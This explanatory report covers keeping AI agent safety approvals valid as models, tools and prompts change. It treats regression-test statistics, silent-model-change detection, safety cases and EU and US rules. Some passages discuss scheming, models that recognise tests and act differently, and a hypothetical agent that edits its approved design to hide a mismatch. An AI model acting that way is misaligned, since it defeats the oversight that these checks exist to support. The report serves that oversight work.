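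The checker shouldn't decide whether to change an approved design to match the running system. An agent that found the `resend_refund` tool might reasonably infer from the logs that the shop needs a way to resend refunds, and add the tool to the design. The comparison would then show agreement, although nobody with authority had accepted unchecked refunds. It would be safer to let the agent collect evidence and suggest a correction, but give it no permission to edit the design.

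The shop can also test its own checker the way Mamatin and Salov tested Archer. An engineer could make three copies of the system, add a tool to one, disconnect the policy check in another and leave the third unchanged. The checker should flag the first two but not the third. The test will better show what the checker would miss in real use if the engineer includes differences that the checker's developers didn't have in mind, such as a changed permission or a different sentence in the prompt.

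## How can a change in behaviour be told from chance?

If the online shop's supplier changes the model without renaming it, a structural comparison will find nothing, and the change can only show up in the agent's behaviour. But behaviour also varies when nothing has changed, so one odd refund, or even a bad week, is weak evidence of a change.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an unchanged agent's results vary between runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran each of 12 combinations of model, harness and settings ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. The share of tasks an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Setting the temperature (the deliberate randomness in choosing words) to zero didn't remove the variation, because the servers that run a model also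 introduce small differences. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

A company that runs its tests once before an update and once after could easily mistake chance variation for a decline. Averaging a few runs may not be enough to prevent this. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared pairings of coding agent and model by their averages over three runs, and the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws.

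### Regression tests for agents

A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases after a change to check that what worked before still works. One run per case is enough for most ordinary software, but to test an agent, the tester has to run the cases many times on both versions, choose what to measure, and use a statistical test to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. Some teams also frequently run canary tasks, which are a few cases with characteristic answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends these for detecting that a supplier has updated its model.

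At the shop, a case could be a message about a cracked kettle, sent to a test copy of the system. The tester could record the outcome, the tools the agent called, or the order of the calls. Exact wording is a poor measure because an agent can give the same correct answer in many ways. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) tested agents that revise their own skills. On hidden tests that included reworded cases, the pass rate fell by 26.2 percentage points with exact matching and by 5.8 points with tests of broader behavioural requirements.

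*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that repeated runs agree more on which tools to call, and in what order, than on the inputs to those tools. A change in tool order is therefore easier to distinguish from chance, but a change in an input, such as the amount of a refund, can be more important to detect. Averages can also hide unreliability. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt, but only 15.5% on all of five attempts. For a safeguard, the rate of success on every attempt is more relevant than the average.

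Scoring each step separately can make a test more sensitive. In simulated updates, the step-by-step method in *AgentEval* (2026) detected 94% of regressions, and 88% of its alarms were correct. Scoring only the final result took four times as many test cases for the same statistical power. Results were less clear in a pilot with real agents, where 8 of 23 alarms were genuine, 12 were borderline and 3 were false. *Self-Regression-Test* reports similar accuracy on 600 prepared edits, half of them harmful. Its method missed 11% of the harmful edits and wrongly reversed 8% of the others. It did somewhat worse on updates that agents had proposed during normal runs.

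### How many runs the shop needs

Suppose the system prompt tells the agent to email a member of staff whenever a customer reports an injury. Before approval, the agent failed to pass on 1% of these cases, and the shop wants to know if an update raises the rate to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the power). If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates, the number of runs it needs for each version is about

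$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.039}{0.0004} \approx 765$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are taken from the normal distribution for the chosen significance level and power. A slightly more exact formula gives about 770 runs. In that many runs, the shop should expect roughly 8 failures from the old version and 23 from the new one. The number of runs needed depends heavily on how much the failure rate rises.

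| Failure rate rises from 1% to | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2,320 |
| 3% | 770 |
| 5% | 280 |
| 10% | 100 |

In about 22% of comparisons with only 100 runs per version, an agent that fails 3% of the time would produce no more failures than one that fails 1% of the time.

A perfect result also shows less than it seems to. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs would be

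$$0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%$$

300 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. At that rate, a shop that receives 1,000 injury reports a year could still mishandle about ten of them. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asks most questions in six wordings but treats each question as one unit, because answers to the same question tend to agree. If the shop ran ten injury messages 77 times each, it would learn a lot about how the agent handles those ten messages but much less about how it handles new ones.

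The cost depends on the agent. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 770 runs of each version would cost $7,700 to $23,100 in total. The short customer-service and coding tasks in Bhardwaj's experiments cost about 0.3 cents each, so the same number of runs would cost less than $5. The shop can also save the results from the old version and pay only for runs of the new one.

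Running fewer of the cases also saves money. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 10% of a set of programming tasks based on how agents had behaved on them before. This cut token use by about 90% and kept the median error in the estimated success rate below 5%. That is accurate enough to reveal a large decline in programming ability, but the error could be bigger than the rise the shop wants to detect.

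### Many measures and repeated looks

The shop will probably want to watch more than one failure rate. If it tracks 20 independent measures and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the measures, so the shop would test each one at 0.25%. It would then need about 1,460 runs per version instead of 770. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), a study of monitoring for machine-learning systems, several common detectors raised alarms on multiple days when there was no drift. The correction greatly reduced the false alarms but also made the detectors less sensitive.

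Combining all the measures into one score, as the Agent Stability Index does, isn't a good solution. Kaplan deliberately trained models on harmful advice and found that the resulting change was concentrated in particular traits, so a single overall score would have missed it. It seems better to choose a few measures in advance, one for each important safeguard, and to treat any other difference as a lead to investigate. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) finds such leads in one part of the data and tests them on another.

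Checking one measure repeatedly also causes false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applied an ordinary test at the 5% level each time a new result arrived. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed.

A sequential test allows for repeated checks. Suppose the shop knows the old failure rate was 1% and wants to distinguish it from 3%. It starts with an evidence score of 1. Each failure multiplies the score by 3, because a failure is three times as likely at the higher rate, and each correct handover multiplies it by about 0.98 (0.97 divided by 0.99). With the same error rates as before, the shop raises an alarm if the score reaches 16 (0.80/0.05), accepts the new version if it falls to 0.21 (0.20/0.95), and otherwise keeps testing. Three failures in the first 28 runs would trigger the alarm, and 77 runs without a failure would lead to acceptance. An agent with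 a 3% failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of completing 77 runs without a failure, which is part of the 20% risk of a miss that the shop accepted.

Bhardwaj reports that a sequential test reduced the average number of runs from 100 to 22. But the agents passed every trial and Bhardwaj introduced no faults, so this saving applies to the easiest case. Bhardwaj also reports 86% detection power for "behavioural fingerprints", which combine features such as response length and the sequence of steps. This figure reflects sensitivity to any variation in behaviour, and without a measured false-alarm rate it doesn't show how well the method would detect a harmful change.

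The scores themselves may drift if a language model acts as the judge, because its supplier can update it too. Li has the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. Neither the answers nor the labels change, so a lasting shift in these scores must come from the judge. The method correctly identified a silent change of judge version in all 60 runs, and a stricter judging prompt in 110 of 120. It cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score everything, while a less sensitive version cost 21% as much.

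### Silent changes in a hosted model

To find out whether the supplier has changed the model, the shop can use any input to which the old and new models would respond differently, even one unrelated to refunds. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a comparison of two distributions. The tester collects many responses from a reference model and from the supplier's service, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Ordinary benchmark scores are less useful for this. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), models compressed to save money scored about the same as the originals.

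Some suppliers return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token. They average each probability across these requests, because the probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, and compare the averages with earlier ones. The method could detect changes as small as one step of further training. However, only 23% of the services they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned probabilities.

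*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the text a model returns. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are practically tied. At temperature zero, an unchanged model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to the model can make it give the same one every time. Three identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change, since an unchanged model with an even tie would give them 25% of the time. The probability that this would happen on all of five independent prompts is only about 0.1%. The researchers therefore use five prompts, and in live monitoring they counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

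A supplier could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that scores how surprising each response would be if it came from the promised model. The test adjusts for settings that shift all responses together, such as temperature, then counts the responses that still look unusual. With the same number of requests, two older tests detected none of this substitution when set to tolerate legitimate settings.

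In the table, AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first three methods have no single false-alarm rate because the rate depends on where the user sets the threshold.

| Method | Requires | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the supplier | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | AUC 0.92 |
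| Border inputs | Text only | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | AUC 0.90 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text only | $146 a year for hourly checks, or $67 at temperature zero | AUC 0.67, or 0.88 at temperature zero |
| API-TAIL | Text and a copy of the model | Under $0.16 for 200 requests, plus computing time | With 10% of requests substituted, detected at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings; false alarms at most 6.9% |

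The AUC figures come from small open models that the researchers altered themselves, and the two studies used different sets of alterations. API-TAIL works only for models that the tester can also run, which rules out most leading commercial ones. It detected nothing in one of its 16 settings.

Both low-cost methods also found apparent changes in live services. Token probabilities indicated 37 changes across 189 services in just over four months, nearly all in open models and none at OpenAI. The suppliers that replied to the researchers would not share details. Border inputs indicated changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. One matched a public notice from the supplier Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another model.

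### What behavioural tests can miss

An alarm from these methods shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. The supplier may have replaced the model or only moved it to new hardware. An alarm gives the shop good reason to run the slower test on injury reports.

Even a change in the agent's decisions may be an improvement. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which two versions of the agent choose different outcomes, such as answering or passing the case to a person. If an update changes the outcome in 4% of the shop's test cases, staff can read those cases and decide which version was right. This measure would miss a refund of $54 that should have been $45, because the outcome is a refund either way.

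Test sets also go out of date. Once the shop extends its return period, its old tests will count some correct refunds as errors. A test set can also preserve old mistakes. In *Self-Regression-Test*, tests that recorded faulty outputs as correct blocked 31% of the fixes for those faults. Retiring suspect tests reduced this to 8%. *RADE* recommends running a fixed test set, for comparison with past results, alongside a fresh one.

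A test gives evidence only about the settings used in it. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. But with reasoning off, its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If the shop tests its agent with reasoning on and later turns reasoning off to save money, the agent could reveal a change that the tests missed.

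Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The models achieved AUCs of 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a model's internal activity suggested it recognised a test in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

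It is less clear how much this recognition affects behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% when it didn't. But the study found no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one case the model carried out the hazardous instruction after reasoning that it might be in a test. Earlier work reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found effects that differ in size and direction between models.

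If both versions of an agent recognise tests equally well and react the same way, much of the effect should cancel out when the shop compares them. But if an update makes the model better at recognising tests, the agent could seem safer without handling real customers any better. The shop can partly guard against this by building its test cases from real messages, with names removed, and by having staff search real conversations for injury reports that the agent never passed on.

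## When does a change make a safety case or an approval out of date?

When a comparison or a test shows that the online shop's agent has changed, someone has to decide whether the approval still holds. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt probably doesn't affect the approval, but a new route to the payment service may undermine it, even if no refund has ever gone through that route. To judge such changes, the shop has to know what the approval was based on, and a safety case is one way to record that.

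### Claims, argument and evidence

Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, as *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe them as made up of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A broad claim usually rests on narrower ones, each with its own evidence.

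Claim 2 of the shop's approved design is that no refund goes out unless the policy check has already allowed that refund. It follows from three narrower claims:

- The refund tool is the agent's only way to pay a customer.
- The refund tool accepts requests only from the policy check.
- The harness waits for the check's decision before it passes a request on.

The shop might have five pieces of evidence for these. A test at every build confirms that only the refund tool uses the payment code. Engineers have listed the live tools and their permissions. In a test copy of the system, they sent 50 forbidden refunds to the policy check, which refused them all. They matched every payment in a month-long trial to an earlier decision by the check. And in 300 test conversations, the agent never tried to pay a customer in any other way.

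| Evidence | After a new model | After an added tool | After an edited prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build test on the payment code | Still good | Good only for tools in the shop's own code | Still good |
| List of live tools and permissions | Still good | Out of date | Still good |
| 50 forbidden refunds refused | Still good | Good for the old route only | Still good |
| Trial payments matched to decisions | True, but of the old model | True, but of the old tools | True, but of the old prompt |
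| 300 test conversations | Out of date | Out of date | Out of date |

None of the narrower claims mentions the model, so claim 2 mostly still holds when the model changes. The 300 conversations tested whether the engineers had overlooked any route to the payment service. The old model never found one, but a more capable model might, so the shop should repeat the conversations. It should also find out what else changed with the model. If the engineers adjusted the harness to suit the new model, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, the shop also needs to gather most of the other evidence again.

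An added tool can do more damage. If it issues goodwill credits, the refund tool is no longer the only way to pay a customer, and the argument fails even though everything the engineers recorded about the refund tool is still correct. A web search tool may be harmless, but the shop has to establish that it can't reach the payment service before relying on the argument again. A tool for resending parcels leaves claim 2 true, but it lets the agent give away a second kettle without a policy check, which whoever accepted the risk of wrong refunds never considered.

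Editing the prompt hardly affects claim 2, but it matters much more for the rule that the agent must email staff about injuries, which exists only in the prompt. All the evidence for that rule comes from the agent's behaviour in tests, so a new model or a changed sentence in the prompt can undermine all of it. The shop would then have to repeat hundreds of test runs. Putting a safeguard in code therefore reduces the retesting needed to approve later changes.

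In most of these examples, the change leaves a claim unsupported without making it false. New tests may well show that the agent is as safe as before, but until someone runs them, the approval relies on evidence about the system as it was before the change.

A safety case can also fail when nobody has changed the agent, as with the customers who split a $600 claim. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) adds that a test may no longer reflect production conditions, or that new evidence from operation may contradict a claim already accepted in the safety case.

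The shop doesn't have to rebuild its whole case after every change. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes reopening only the affected parts and estimating how much work the new evidence for each would take. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, also connects each change to the specific claims, assumptions and tests it affects. It warns against releasing an update just because average benchmark scores have improved.

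### Google DeepMind's scheming-inability case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming when used inside the company. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. To cause such harm, a model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and DeepMind concluded from its tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

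*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, who spent roughly four person-months on it over three months. They found no model of the assured system, meaning a description of what the case covered. "AI model" could have meant the language model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Without a defined boundary, nobody can tell whether a new tool changes the system the case covers or falls outside it.

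The reviewers also found that the case didn't justify how long it would remain valid. DeepMind expected it to hold for "immediate successors" within four months, but didn't tie this to anything measurable. The case relies on the absence of certain abilities, and the reviewers' more basic worry was that developers want to improve many of them. Planning, creativity and an understanding of other people's minds make a product more useful, but they also make stealth easier. Four months is hard to defend as a safe interval if the company spends that time improving these abilities.

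Another of DeepMind's premises was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues answer with two routine changes that caused severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. These examples weaken the premise, though they show the danger of poorly controlled changes more than what a scheming model could do.

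How serious the gaps are depends on the purpose of DeepMind's safety case, which the reviewers couldn't establish. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests it played a part in the release. But DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, which suggests the case was research. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision and set out to show that the system was unsafe. If the case was a research exercise, the lack of an expiry rule is a much smaller fault. The reviewers also praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, and attribute the gaps to the state of the field.

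DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft. The reviewers describe the result as a first response to a published case, not a full exchange with the developer.

They recommend that a safety case state what would make it invalid. A model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats could trigger a new assessment. The case should define its limits by model version, setting and measurable capability levels. The shop could state that its case covers one named model with three tools, used for refunds to its own customers, and lapses if any of these changes.

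### Safety cases that expect updates

Lee and colleagues offer the continuous-evolution pattern, a reusable outline for systems that keep changing. Its main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. The developer supports this claim by showing that it followed a formal change procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one in safety tests, that ongoing safety indicators are within limits set in advance, and that someone approved the revised case.

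Comparing each update only with the previous version can miss a gradual decline. Suppose each of four updates raises the share of injury reports that the shop's agent fails to pass on by half a percentage point, from 1% to 3% in all. By the same formula and with the same error rates as in the earlier injury tests, detecting the first rise, from 1% to 1.5%, would take about 7,700 runs of each version. With 770 runs of each, the shop would have about one chance in seven of detecting it, so each update would probably pass. If the shop instead compared the latest version with the one it originally approved, the same 770 runs would give it an 80% chance of detecting the full rise. The outline would be safer if it required both comparisons.

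Lee and colleagues don't try the pattern on a real system. Their worked example, an AI system that helps score government tenders, uses a different pattern.

A dynamic safety case also connects its claims to live measurements. Lee and colleagues describe a proposal by Cârlan and colleagues for software that helps developers revise a case as the system changes. They also list obstacles, including the volume of operational data, the difficulty of automatically updating an argument when behaviour changes, and the lack of common standards.

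Some of the shop's claims would suit this well. A program could compare each payment with the policy check's decisions and report a mismatch within minutes. The program would be less useful for checking the claim that the refund tool is the only way to pay a customer. That claim becomes false as soon as another way exists, which may be long before anyone uses it.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a hypothetical developer claims that its safeguards will remain in place and effective throughout the deployment. It also claims that it will correct any growing risk within one month of identifying it, so its evaluations have to forecast risk at least one month ahead. The month is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need.

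The period of validity can be based on how long the organisation would take to notice a problem and correct it, because the evidence has to hold for at least that long. If the shop matches payments to decisions every night and can switch off refunds within an hour, the evidence has to hold for about a day. If it checks the records once a month, the evidence has to hold for the whole month.

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes measuring the delay in noticing, which it calls invalidation latency. An auditor edits a prompt, changes a tool's permissions or removes some monitoring data, then times how long the organisation takes to recognise which claims no longer have support. Dykstra acknowledges that the mechanisms for doing this are still largely unspecified. The test would still be useful to the shop because it requires no theory of how agents drift.

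An outdated safety case can also mislead people during an emergency. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a team responding to a jailbreak (an input that gets round a model's safeguards) posted on social media. The team might consult the safety case from the system's release to decide whether the existing safeguards are sufficient. If the safeguards have changed since then, the team could reach the wrong answer.

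### What the law counts as a material change

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before release to establish that a high-risk AI system meets its requirements. Most of the duties fall on the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) quotes Article 3(23), which defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The law treats a system modified in this way as a new system, which needs a new assessment.

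The definition sets no numerical threshold. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a model whose rate of recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8% after fine-tuning (further training for a particular use). The paper leaves it to legal judgement whether even a drop of that size requires a new assessment.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. As *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) explains, a change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. An agent that saves examples from past conversations might qualify if its provider had specified what it may save and how much its behaviour may change. The exception probably doesn't cover changes that a model supplier makes without notice,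 because the provider could hardly have described them in advance.

The duty to keep technical documentation up to date covers more changes than those that require a new assessment. Annex IV of the Act requires a description of relevant changes the provider makes to the system during its life. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this requirement into questions for providers, such as how they separate relevant changes from minor ones and whether they record the date, the person responsible and the reason.

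An amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the EU AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. These sections contain the requirements that a conformity assessment examines.

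The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk. The stand-alone high-risk categories include employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. But if the shop let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, it might be assessing their creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. The agent's legal position could therefore change even if its model and harness stayed the same.

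A company that deploys someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies that system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that this gives deployers a reason to change a system's prompts instead of fine-tuning its model, and then argue that the change was minor. Both methods may have the same effect on behaviour. The argument may not succeed, because the legal definition of a substantial modification depends on a change's consequences, not on the method. However, a regulator would have to learn of the edit before it could reject the argument.

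Data protection law applies to the shop in any case. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that looks up records, logs conversations and sends emails, all of which involve personal data. It also reports February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority, which calls for separating an agent's memory by user and purpose, limiting how long it is kept and making it erasable. If the shop's agent started keeping notes about customers indefinitely, the shop could have a legal problem well before anyone noticed a change in its refunds.

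California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description.

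New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also cover large frontier developers, take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits will be due whether or not anything has changed.

None of these three state laws is aimed at a shop that rents a model. They may require its supplier to publish useful information, but the shop can't assume it will hear about every update. For example, a fault in how the supplier distributes requests among servers is unlikely to count as a modified model.

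US medical device regulation has a closer equivalent to the EU's planned changes. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The plan sets out the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make them and the results each must achieve. If a change such as retraining follows the plan and achieves the required results, the manufacturer doesn't need a new marketing submission.

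The shop isn't subject to the rule, but it could borrow this idea. Its risk manager could pre-approve any change to the tone of the agent's emails, as long as the agent still passes a fixed set of refund and injury tests. A change to a refund condition would fall outside the plan.

American banks have less official guidance. According to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, the federal guidance of 17 April 2026 on managing model risk leaves out generative and agentic AI, and there is no official US template for controlling changes to agents.

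### Re-approve at every change, or on a fixed date?

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes an autonomy certificate, which states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The levels run from 1, where a person directs the work, to 5, where a person can only observe the agent and stop it. An outside body would test the agent and issue the certificate for a specific combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate. The developer would then have to apply again, though a minor update might be approved faster.

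For large refunds, the shop's agent would be at about level 4, where a person approves important actions. If the staff began to approve every request without reading it, the agent would in practice be close to level 5. The certificate would remain valid because nothing it lists had changed. Feng and colleagues recognise that users may approve without thinking, but they leave open how to prevent it.

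Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, also argues that material changes should trigger a new approval even when no scheduled review is due, partly because they can make past decisions hard to check. In an experiment with credit data, a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, which was enough to cross the lending threshold. An auditor who had only the new model couldn't reproduce the original refusal. The shop would have the same problem if a customer disputed a six-month-old decision, so it should save the evidence for old decisions before it accepts a new model.

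A full review at every change is rarely possible. The review of DeepMind's case took three months. OpenAI released major updates to GPT-4o about every ten weeks on average, so a three-month review would often still be under way when the next update arrived. Smaller changes are far more frequent. If the shop's risk manager had to re-approve the whole system after every prompt edit, they would probably develop approval fatigue.

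Re-approval after changes also depends on someone noticing them. A supplier may replace a model without announcing it, and an engineer in a hurry may describe a new tool as a minor fix. Some of the most important developments aren't seen as changes, such as staff becoming less careful or customers learning to split their claims.

A periodic review can find all of these, as well as a series of small edits that each seemed harmless, but it finds them late. If a change is equally likely to happen at any time of year, an annual review leaves it in place for six months on average. That may be acceptable for a clumsy email template, but not for a tool that pays customers without a policy check.

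It therefore makes sense for the shop to do both, and to match the amount of work to the claims a change affects. A new tool should wait until the person who accepted the original risk has looked at the argument again. A new model should wait for fresh behavioural tests, and an edit to the tone of an email needs only a quick run of the standard ones. Someone other than the person who wants the change should decide whether it is minor. The whole approval should still expire on a fixed date, perhaps after a year, and that review should compare the agent with the original approved design as well as with last month's version.

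## Which practices keep safety documents true to the running system?

The online shop can re-approve its agent after a change only if it has an accurate record of what it approved and what has changed since. Engineers call the work of keeping this record configuration management. Quessadda-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, takes its main activities from long-established software standards. At the shop, they would look roughly like this:

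1. **Identify the parts.** Engineers list everything that affects what the agent does, including the prompt, the tool definitions, the harness's packages and their default settings.
2. **Fix a baseline.** They record the exact version of each part at approval.
3. **Control changes.** Nobody alters a listed part until someone with authority agrees.
4. **Record status.** A log shows which versions are live, who changed them and why.
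5. **Audit.** Someone regularly compares the running system with the record.

A mistake in the list weakens every later step that relies on it. For example, if nobody lists the approvals that the harness saves, nobody will control them or look for them in an audit.

### Millstone's refuelling

The nuclear power industry has worked for decades, under legal supervision, to keep its safety documents true to its running plants. The operator of a US plant describes the plant in a final safety analysis report, which is part of its application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for an operating licence. The report then serves as a baseline.

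Two federal rules help keep the safety report consistent with the plant. Section 50.59 (eCFR) lets the operator change the plant or procedures described in the report without a licence amendment, but only under certain conditions. The rule determines when a change needs prior approval, not whether it is safe (NRC, 1997). Section 50.71(e) requires the operator to update the report periodically.

In October 1993, the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut reported that its Unit 1 had operated outside its design bases during refuelling. The amount of the reactor core that plant staff moved into the spent fuel pool didn't match the assumptions in the safety analysis report. By July 1995 the owner had asked for permission to move the full core routinely. In November 1995 the chairman of the NRC, the nuclear regulator, asked its staff what would have led the agency to recognise the problem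 sooner.

*Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997) lists the causes that the owner identified. The safety analysis report contained errors and omissions, and staff didn't fully understand how the plant's licensing and design documents fitted together. The procedure for maintaining the report was also faulty and would not have kept it accurate even if everyone had followed it precisely. The shop's procedure would have a similar fault if it required an update to the design document only when an engineer changed the code, because the warehouse company could rewrite a tool definition without triggering an update.

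The NRC found many discrepancies in the documents of other plants too. When its staff approved changes, they had relied partly on information in documents that the operator could alter without any formal control. At the shop, an engineer might promise the risk manager by email that staff will read every injury report within an hour. If the approval depends on that promise, the promise belongs in the approved design, where someone would have to review any change to it.

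Older plants also tended to have shorter, less detailed safety analysis reports, so the rule on changes covered fewer of their features. A company could similarly reduce its paperwork by describing its agent vaguely.

The NRC's reviewers found few discrepancies of safety significance across the industry, although special inspections at the Millstone owner's plants did find significant ones. The system partly worked, since the owner itself reported the departure and inspectors had a document to compare the plant with. But checking was expensive. The NRC budgeted $4.5 million a year, plus one full-time employee, for 12 design inspections, or about $375,000 each. Thompson warns that verifying every commitment regardless of its importance could take inspectors away from matters that affect safe operation.

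### A safety case that missed the fire risk

A safety document can also be wrong from the start. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct (executive summary, republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

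Modifications to the Nimrod aircraft had contributed to the danger. The manufacturer fitted one part of the duct system in about 1969, added another in about 1979, and installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. The aircraft's safety case, written between 2001 and 2005, was the best opportunity to notice that these parts were dangerous together. It cost more than £400,000, according to the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

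BAE Systems, which did most of the early work on the safety case, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the hazard from the duct. A Ministry of Defence team later classed that hazard as tolerable. The review also found many factual errors, and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) says that nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped to write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed. He also criticises military safety cases in general for describing old aircraft as they were designed, ignoring wear and maintenance.

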